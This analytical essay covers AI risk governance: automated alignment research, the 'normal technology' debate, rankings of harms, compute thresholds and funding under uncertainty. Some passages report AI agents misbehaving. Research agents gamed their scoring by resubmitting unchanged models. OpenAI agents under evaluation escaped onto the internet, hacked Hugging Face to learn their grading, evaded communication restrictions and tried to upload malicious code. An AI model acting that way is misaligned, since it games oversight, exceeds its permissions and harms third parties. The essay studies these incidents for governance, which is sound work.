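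Preventing misuse requires more than good average behaviour, because attackers can try again. If a jailbreak works 1 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Researchers can already measure many of these failures, and AI can help reduce them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the small model's scores in mathematics, general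 knowledge or following instructions.

They scored each method on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, achieves half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored above zero only if it improved every benchmark. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the Petri audits.

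Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, since only they could learn from their results. Their score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, so its score was not due to those examples alone.

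These methods would probably not carry over to a brain-like successor, because about three quarters of them trained the model on its own answers, which requires a model that already behaves well some of the time. Using agents to optimise against benchmarks might carry over if people could build good benchmarks for the new system. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

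Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent trying harder to evade detection could do more damage. They did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make agents more capable. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each attempt to fix those would take far longer than 30 minutes.

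## What the sceptical case implies for governance and the ranking of harms

People who doubt that AI will become revolutionary often conclude that governments should deal first with fraud, accidents and job loss. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but would put more urgent harms first, citing signs of slowing progress and researchers' limited resources. The models of 2026 have made the evidence of a slowdown out of date, but the most influential argument for similar priorities never relied on that evidence.

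### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet. The two Princeton computer scientists call such technologies "normal" because people and institutions decide how to use them, however large the effects. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, and they separate three stages:

- *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
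- *Innovation* turns those methods into products that people and companies can use.
- *Adoption* is the decision by a person or company to use a product. Its spread through society, called diffusion, may also require new laws and new ways of organising work.

Different factors slow each stage. Invention slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did in the decades when the field neglected neural networks. Innovation slows where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero needed only hours of play against itself to master chess, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that the cars were safe at each step before collecting more experience on the road.

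Diffusion is usually the slowest stage. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Suppose a new method takes two years to invent, five to turn into products and 15 to spread. If AI made invention instantaneous, the whole process would shrink only from 22 years to 20. The thesis therefore doesn't require models to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make this explicit in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

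Two different arguments thus lead to similar priorities. One holds that AI's capabilities will level off, and the other that society will be slow to use whatever capabilities AI has. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against the first but has no bearing on how quickly hospitals change their procedures. If most companies reorganised around AI within two years, that would undermine the second argument without showing that models can do original science. Narayanan and Kapoor aren't sceptics about transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, because his definition sets no speed and the industrial revolution also took decades.

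The example is weakest where it assumes that AI does not affect the later stages. An agent that uses a company's existing software might need far less reorganisation than an electric motor did. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of what organisations know is unwritten, and that regulation and habit change slowly whatever the technology. They have also narrowed their claim. In 2025 they wrote that their argument applied even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This exception matters because AI has already begun to speed up AI research.

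### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely on resilience and reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation measures include licences for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A marketer and a thief can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so restrictions on the model either block honest uses or fail to stop the thief. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training work against the attack whether a person or a model wrote the email.

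They also argue that nonproliferation is brittle. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, and training costs keep falling. If everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw can affect every product built on them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Most of the measures they recommend, such as protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government, would help however AI develops. They acknowledge that others involve a trade-off. Encouraging competition and open models spreads defensive tools if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

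### Which harms move up or down

A harm can rise in the ranking because it becomes more likely or because the harms above it become less likely. The table therefore shows how the size of each risk would change.

| Harm | If capabilities level off | If capabilities grow but adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control | Smaller | Little change |
| Cyberattack | Stays near today's level | Larger for organisations slow to defend themselves |
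| Biological misuse | Smaller | Little change |
| Mass persuasion | Stays near today's level | Little change |
| Military error | Stays near today's level | Little change, as armed forces already use AI |
| Job loss | Smaller | More gradual |
| Discrimination | Little change | Spreads more slowly |
| Concentration of power | Extreme forms less likely | Favours companies that already have customers |
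| Financial crash | Larger | Larger |

The two routes differ most on misuse and loss of control. Slow adoption delays harms that depend on millions of organisations changing how they work, but a criminal can misuse AI, or a laboratory can lose control of a system, before those organisations change.

### Loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also expect ordinary caution to eliminate dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

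An incident at OpenAI in 2026 tested this reasoning. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Agents under evaluation had also used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and tried to upload malicious code to a software repository.

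In *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that the intruders reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) objects to a viral description of the agents as "secret AI civilizations". But Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher whose criticism Marcus endorses, accepts that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" and that developers must contain such tests much better.

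The incident supports the case for resilience, since ordinary security could have stopped the agents. It also weakens the claim that AI's risks arise when companies deploy it. OpenAI was still testing these agents, and tests meant to catch dangerous systems caused the harm. A limit on capability would make permanent loss of control less likely, because people could keep correcting such failures. Slow adoption would offer much less protection, because a system can escape from a laboratory before anyone adopts it.

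### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Because of a leap in hacking ability, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Even if capabilities advanced no further, attackers would eventually have tools this good.

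Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about cybersecurity. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until it fails, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. They are freely available, yet have mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. This is a good precedent for Google or Microsoft, but a weaker one for a hospital. If attackers can exploit a flaw one day after its publication and the hospital takes 60 days to install the fix, the hospital is exposed for 59 days, however good the defensive tools are.

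Slow adoption therefore makes this danger worse, even though it makes job losses more gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers need not wait for slow organisational change, and they list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk.

Biological misuse depends more on future capabilities. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from text. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. About 5 per cent of those with models completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a sizeable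 benefit, and it tested models from mid-2025.

That result is fairly reassuring if models stop improving, but if they keep improving, someone will have to repeat the trial with each generation. Slow adoption doesn't make the risk less worrying, because a single group could cause a pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that screening orders for synthetic DNA helps prevent it in either case. Screening is worth having regardless, but the comparison with the internet fails if a model can teach a novice the practical steps that a web page leaves out.

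### Persuasion and military error

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. A year later, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving money away is against a person's financial interest, but many people are glad to have given, so the result counts against the prediction without quite refuting it.

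Covert influence looks much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The immediate danger therefore comes more from chatbots that openly canvass people, cheaply and around the clock, than from chatbots that secretly change their users' views. That danger already exists, and neither version of the sceptical case reduces it.

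Military errors don't require further progress in AI either. During the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI system Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

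The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, so the extent of AI's role is unknown. But out-of-date information becomes more dangerous as the time for checking each target shrinks, and a more capable model would not help if its records still showed a military site where there was now a school.

The case also exposes a gap in the argument from slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cautious adoption where mistakes are serious, partly because regulators enforce it, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. No comparable outside regulator approves targeting software, and commanders at war have strong reasons to hurry.

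### Jobs, discrimination and concentrated power

Both routes make sudden mass unemployment less likely. Researchers have so far measured small employment effects, mainly among junior workers, though Narayanan and Kapoor note substantial losses among copywriters and translators. Gradual change gives people more time to retrain, but slow adoption elsewhere doesn't help translators who have already lost most of their clients.

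Discrimination and unfair automated decisions depend least on new technology. In earlier work, Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues compiled about 50 cases where machine learning was used to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used statistical techniques that are decades old. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and a warning after that point is of little use to the doctor.

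Even simple arithmetic can do serious damage if a government applies it to enough people. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, compared welfare claims with yearly income spread evenly across the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and then lost the job would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight all year, including while claiming benefits. The government wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and a halt in AI progress would not have prevented this.

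If capabilities level off, the effect on concentration of power is mixed. Competitors can catch up, and one company or country is less likely to gain a decisive lead. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed models. But customers, data centres and control over popular software would then matter more than having the best model, and these favour large companies.

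Surveillance is a danger even with present models. A person would need more than eight working years to read a million messages at one minute each. This used to limit what a government could do with the messages it intercepted, but language models remove most of that limit.

### A financial crash

If the sceptics are right, investors have overestimated AI, so a crash is the one harm that their case clearly makes more likely. Four technology companies planned about $650 billion of capital spending for 2026. If the assets last five years and investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, the companies would have to earn about $170 billion from them in each of those years, after running costs, to justify that single year's spending.

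Slow adoption alone could cause the same trouble. If those earnings began three years late, the companies would have to make about $500 billion in each of the remaining two years. Investors whose chips wore out before customers had learned to use the models would lose money, even if the models were excellent. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is therefore bad news for investors, even though it predicts large benefits eventually.

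The damage from an AI crash would depend on who had lent the money. The fall in technology shares after 2000 wiped out trillions of dollars but caused only a mild recession in the United States. The housing crash of 2008 was far worse because banks had lent heavily against houses. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that share prices could fall sharply if expectations about AI became less optimistic. Regulators can examine how much AI investment relies on debt without deciding whether those expectations are right.

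### What policy instruments assume about scaling

| Instrument | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Training computation is a fair guide to danger |
| Export controls | Rivals need large numbers of advanced chips |
| Release restrictions | Others will take a useful length of time to catch up |
| Liability | Victims can identify who harmed them, and that party can pay |
| Sector rules | Regulators can judge each use separately |
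| Defensive investment | Defenders can put the money to use in time |

Compute thresholds depend most directly on the scaling hypothesis. In 2023 a US executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any existing model had used, according to Lawfare. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which its developer must then assess and reduce.

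A threshold based on computation can quickly become outdated. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took too little computation to count as frontier models under California's definition, although some advanced the frontier. If better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability sixfold each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

If the sceptics were right, a fixed threshold would fail in the opposite way, by capturing enormous models that were no more dangerous than smaller ones. Thresholds still work as a first filter, since they exempt small companies without anyone having to test their models. The EU can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's abilities justify it.

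Export controls rest on a similar assumption. They are most effective if progress requires ever more chips, and less so if a rival can compensate with better algorithms. If adoption is the bottleneck, a chip shortage may still hurt a country, which also needs chips to run AI for millions of users. The controls would then slow its economy more than its research.

Release restrictions can only buy time, and Epoch AI measured roughly how much in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The value of a six-month delay depends on how quickly defenders fix their flaws. If they fix 5 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed about a quarter by the end, and if they fix 20 per cent, about three quarters. Restricting a model and strengthening defences therefore work best together, although the debate often treats them as alternatives.

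Liability suits harms that are limited and easy to trace. The Hugging Face intrusion looked like an ideal case, with a known victim, a known cause and a wealthy company responsible. But Novak (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to donate $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. Novak took his remarks as a hint that Hugging Face was too small to fight frontier developers in court. Liability is even less useful against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible or destroy the courts. A revised EU directive will treat software as a product in liability law from 9 December 2026, which should help people with conventional injuries.

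The case for sector rules and defensive investment depends least on whether scaling succeeds. After a sudden stock market collapse in 2010, which many people blamed partly on automated trading, US regulators introduced new rules to pause trading in falling shares, without needing a theory of machine intelligence. But such measures depend heavily on competent government. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan sums up preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". By May 2026 he and Kapoor were calling the US government's record on resilience underwhelming.

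### When an intervention is extraordinary

That assessment comes from Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor propose three tests. An intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it:

- restricts an activity because of harms that people anticipate but have not yet seen;
- limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
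- bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through emergency powers.

An executive order banning open-weight models would meet all three criteria. California's law is much milder because a legislature passed it and it mostly requires companies to disclose information. The authors also consider US export controls on chips a modest intervention, though a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

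The tests are useful, but whether the first test works depends on the kind of harm. Waiting for evidence makes sense if society can recover from the early cases, as it can from most fraud, but the evidence would come too late for a harm that nobody can reverse. The second test assumes that the danger comes from a malicious user. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's own agents did the damage, so rules on how OpenAI tests them would restrict the responsible party.

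The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay and agrees that AI's economic effects so far look normal, with average growth and US unemployment below 5 per cent. But he asks what happens if their view is wrong, since AI might improve itself, which cars never did even though they changed the world. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 per cent.

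Thompson also argues that AI models can gain abilities that their developers did not expect. The reply quotes him as saying that treating AI as abnormal would compel governments to stop companies from selling products "on the grounds that they're too dangerous". Unexpected abilities are a serious challenge to resilience, because a hospital can't prepare for an attack that nobody has imagined. General precautions such as backups would limit the damage, but how much would depend on the attack.

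Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. For instance, a model can't speed up a clinical trial by rewriting its own code. This answer is less convincing for cyberattacks, where a system needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much harm AI could do through computers alone.

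Other critics reject the word "normal" itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Watters (2026) objects from the other side in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the label has misled people and say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

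### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Many people who want to focus on conventional harms think warnings about extinction do damage by diverting attention. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030.

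*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then rated their concern about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

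This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which people have a fixed supply of worry. With about a thousand people in a group, such an experiment can usually detect a shift of an eighth of a standard deviation, so the headlines probably had no large distracting effect. But reading a few headlines once is different from months of coverage. The experiments also measured what people felt, which can increase without taking time or money from anything else. A parliamentary committee has a limited number of days for hearings, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on one problem can't spend it on another.

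A better test of Sinha's claim would count hearings, bills and grants on each kind of harm before and after events such as the Hugging Face intrusion. California provides some evidence against the claim, though a single state can't show what usually happens. In autumn 2025 it passed both its law on catastrophic risks from frontier models and a law on companion chatbots, which covers present harms such as conversations about suicide.

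### How officials have used the sceptical case

Doubts about AGI can also hinder regulation. In August 2025, after the launch of GPT-5, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because the leading models had similar capabilities, with none far ahead of the rest. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. Sacks was also a leading advocate of stopping states from regulating AI, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

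Sacks's observation about competing models was reasonable when he made it, and it weakens the case for rules aimed at a single runaway system. It isn't an argument against state laws on discrimination, fraud or chatbots for children, because the harms these laws address don't depend on AGI. If AI is normal technology, such laws become more important. Narayanan and Kapoor support new regulation when AI enters areas where mistakes have serious consequences.

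Opposition to regulation does not depend on scepticism either. Sinha reports that in September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it "wins". A government that believes it is in a race for superintelligence can cite the race as a reason to resist restrictions, just as easily as it once cited the failure of AGI to appear.

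## Choosing priorities when the sceptical case may be wrong

A foundation or government has to spend this year's budget before anyone settles the dispute about scaling, but it can do so without picking a side. A funder who is 60 per cent sure that current methods will fall short should spend differently from one who is 95 per cent sure, although both are sceptics. The size of the difference depends on several other numbers, which people argue about much less.

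### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a funder is choosing between two programmes for the next 20 years. Programme A studies how to keep control of AI systems far more capable than people. It is worth 100 units if transformative AI arrives in that time and nothing if it doesn't. Programme B helps banks and their customers resist fraud, and is worth 15 units either way.

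Let p be the probability that the current paradigm produces transformative AI within the 20 years. The expected value of A is then 100p, which is 50 units at p = 0.5 and 10 units at p = 0.1. B is better when p is below 0.15.

That calculation leaves out any successor method, which most prominent sceptics expect sooner or later. Let q be the probability that a successor brings transformative AI in the same period if the current paradigm does not, and let s be the share of A's value that would carry over to it. The expected value of A becomes

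100 × (p + (1 − p)qs)

With p = 0.1, q = 0.3 and s = 0.5, this comes to 23.5 units, so A leads again. B can never get ahead with these values of q and s, because even a funder certain that scaling would fail (p = 0) would value A at 15 units, the same as B. To prefer B, a sceptic also has to believe that a successor is unlikely or that little of the work would carry over. At p = 0.1, lowering s to 0.1 reduces A to 12.7 units, and lowering q to 0.1 instead reduces it to 14.5.

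Funders can usually split their money between programmes, and the first million spent on a programme tends to achieve more than the last. Suppose each programme's value grows with the square root of its share of the budget, so that four times the money does twice as much good. The best share for A is then a²/(a² + b²), where a and b are the expected values of A and B if each received the whole budget.

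| p | Value of A, no successor possible | Best share for A | Value of A, q = 0.3 and s = 0.5 | Best share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 92% | 57.5 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 80% | 40.5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31% | 23.5 | 71% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 15 | 50% |

A funder who becomes much more sceptical should therefore move money from A to B, but rarely all of it. The possibility of a successor makes the shift much smaller.

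### Which numbers are hardest to know

There is more evidence about p than about the other numbers, though informed people still disagree widely about it. A very low value is hard to defend. The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), says he is sceptical about imminent superintelligence but finds no conclusive argument for his view, and he thinks this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also notes that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

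Doubt about an argument also limits how low p can go. Suppose a sceptic is 90 per cent sure of an argument that implies a p of 0.01, and would put p at 0.4 if the argument were wrong. The sceptic's overall p should be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.05, and 0.04 of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

The evidence for q is much thinner, consisting mainly of rules of thumb and the sceptics' own guesses. Sutskever's estimate of 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as people do would put q well above 0.3, if such a system were transformative. s depends on the design of a machine that nobody has built. It could be high if the successor contains a language model and close to zero if it never imitates people. But funders can influence s somewhat by favouring research that does not rely on the details of today's models.

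The 100 units are probably the hardest number to estimate, because they depend on how bad losing control would be, how much the programme would reduce the chance of it, and how much weight to give to people not yet born. The figure could even be negative if the research mainly helped companies build more dangerous systems. The 15 units for B are easier to estimate from past fraud, though transformative AI could make fraud much worse or change banking so much that the programme became useless.

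In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan object to basing policy on probabilities like these, because nothing comparable to insurers' accident records supports them. This is a good reason not to trust the second digit of any answer. But it doesn't remove the need to choose, and each choice implies something about the odds. In the example without a successor, someone who funds only B is acting as if p were below 0.15. Judging whether p is above or below such a threshold can be easier than estimating p directly.

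### Unequal costs of error

A common argument for preparing early, which Sarma and colleagues make in their RAND report, does not depend on transformative AI being likely to arrive soon. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and safety failures may follow where the stakes are high. If it arrives only in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring that are useful anyway.

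In the simplest model, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the danger exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would prevent. An evaluation team that costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50 is worth having if the probability is above 2 per cent. A strict licensing system that costs society 20 units to prevent the same loss is worth having only if the probability is above 40 per cent. In the worked example at p = 0.1, the chance of transformative AI by either route is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37 per cent, which is well above the threshold for the evaluation team and slightly below the threshold for licensing.

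The argument therefore supports burdensome precautions only if the danger is fairly likely. Narayanan and Kapoor focus their reply on this point, arguing that drastic interventions designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology, because the main dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality. Sarma and colleagues list some of the drawbacks: compliance favours large companies over start-ups, limits on open models concentrate power, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Such drawbacks are easy to underrate because they are spread across many people and appear late.

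In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked better, but it took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it relies on enriched uranium being hard to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Advanced chips are a partial bottleneck, but better algorithms keep reducing the number a developer needs.

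The encryption case shows that a government can overreact to a new technology. It is a weaker guide to irreversible dangers, because the government could drop its export controls once they proved mistaken, whereas people might be unable to recover from losing control of an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that emergency powers are hard to reverse too. They cite the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite, and expect each new technology to bring demands for further powers.

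### Small probabilities of vast stakes

If the loss L is large enough, C/L is tiny and almost any precaution passes the test. Sarma and colleagues note that, taken to extremes, this argument can justify nearly any level of spending. Philosophers call the willingness to follow it that far "fanaticism". Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with an unarmed mugger who promises a fantastic reward tomorrow in exchange for a wallet today. However unlikely the victim thinks payment is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

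People probably shouldn't solve this problem by ignoring probabilities below some cut-off, and they don't do so consistently. A ten-mile drive in the United States carries a roughly one in eight million risk of a fatal crash, and wearing a seat belt is still sensible. A society that ignored every risk below the cut-off could ignore a thousand risks that together made disaster likely.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that avoiding fanaticism has unattractive consequences. Suppose someone with a certain prize is offered a thousand trades, each of which lowers the chance of winning by 1 per cent of its current value and makes the prize a thousand times better. Each trade looks attractive, but accepting them all leaves a 0.004 per cent chance of an unimaginably large prize. Anyone who wants to avoid that result must either refuse a trade somewhere, turning down an enormous gain to avoid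 a very small extra risk, or give up the principle that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

Karnofsky, who was evaluating charities in 2011, suggested a more practical response, which is to change one's beliefs less when an estimate is less reliable. Suppose programmes of a certain kind are usually worth about 15 units, give or take 10, and a rough calculation puts a new one at 1,000 units, give or take 500. Weighting each figure by one over the square of its uncertainty gives a combined estimate of 15.4 units. A more careful calculation that gave 100 units, give or take 20, would raise the combined estimate to 32. But the method assumes that values follow a bell curve. The damage from pandemics and wars does not, because a few events cause most of it, so high estimates of such dangers should be reduced by less.

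A ban on frontier research might have a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, but also a small chance of making one more likely by pushing the work into secret military laboratories. If both chances are about one in a million and nobody can tell which is larger, the size of the stakes doesn't help in deciding whether to ban the research.

These objections are strongest against someone who thinks that transformative AI is nearly impossible but wants to spend heavily on preparing for it because extinction would be so bad. They matter much less at a probability of 10 or 37 per cent, which ordinary planning takes seriously. Few people would fault a city for preparing for a flood that has a one-in-ten chance of happening in the next 20 years. But a programme can have a tiny chance of making a difference even when the probability of the danger is not tiny, and funders should apply the objections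 to that chance as well.

### RAND's sorting of policies

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding which policies depend on when transformative AI arrives before arguing about when it will. Some investments in institutions are useful whether it arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different paradigm. They include technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination.

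Other policies depend on the timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state their timeline assumptions openly and to time each policy according to the relevant evidence.

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, before its release |
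| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
| Help for displaced workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change |

For security, they advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. For workers, they say governments can wait for job losses before paying for retraining or larger unemployment benefits, but passing the necessary laws and setting up the offices takes years. If AI automated most office work very quickly, retraining might not help, because there might be few new jobs to train for.

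### Which triggers 2026 has met

The RAND report, published in April 2026, gives two examples of events that should make planners reconsider a long timeline. One is AI systems completing several-week software projects by themselves. The other is AI substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research.

By the end of the year, AI was close to the software trigger but had not clearly met it. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success. In November, METR called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, but still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

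How soon a model meets the trigger depends on the success rate required, which Sarma and colleagues did not specify. GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about a work week. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a model should reach two weeks at that success rate within about four months of Astra. If planners require 80 per cent success, and Astra's horizon at that level is four to eight hours, a two-week horizon is 12 to 16 months away.

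Evidence from ordinary work suggests a longer wait for transformative AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 per cent success, extrapolations of METR's chart give task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data show and 41 times longer than Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

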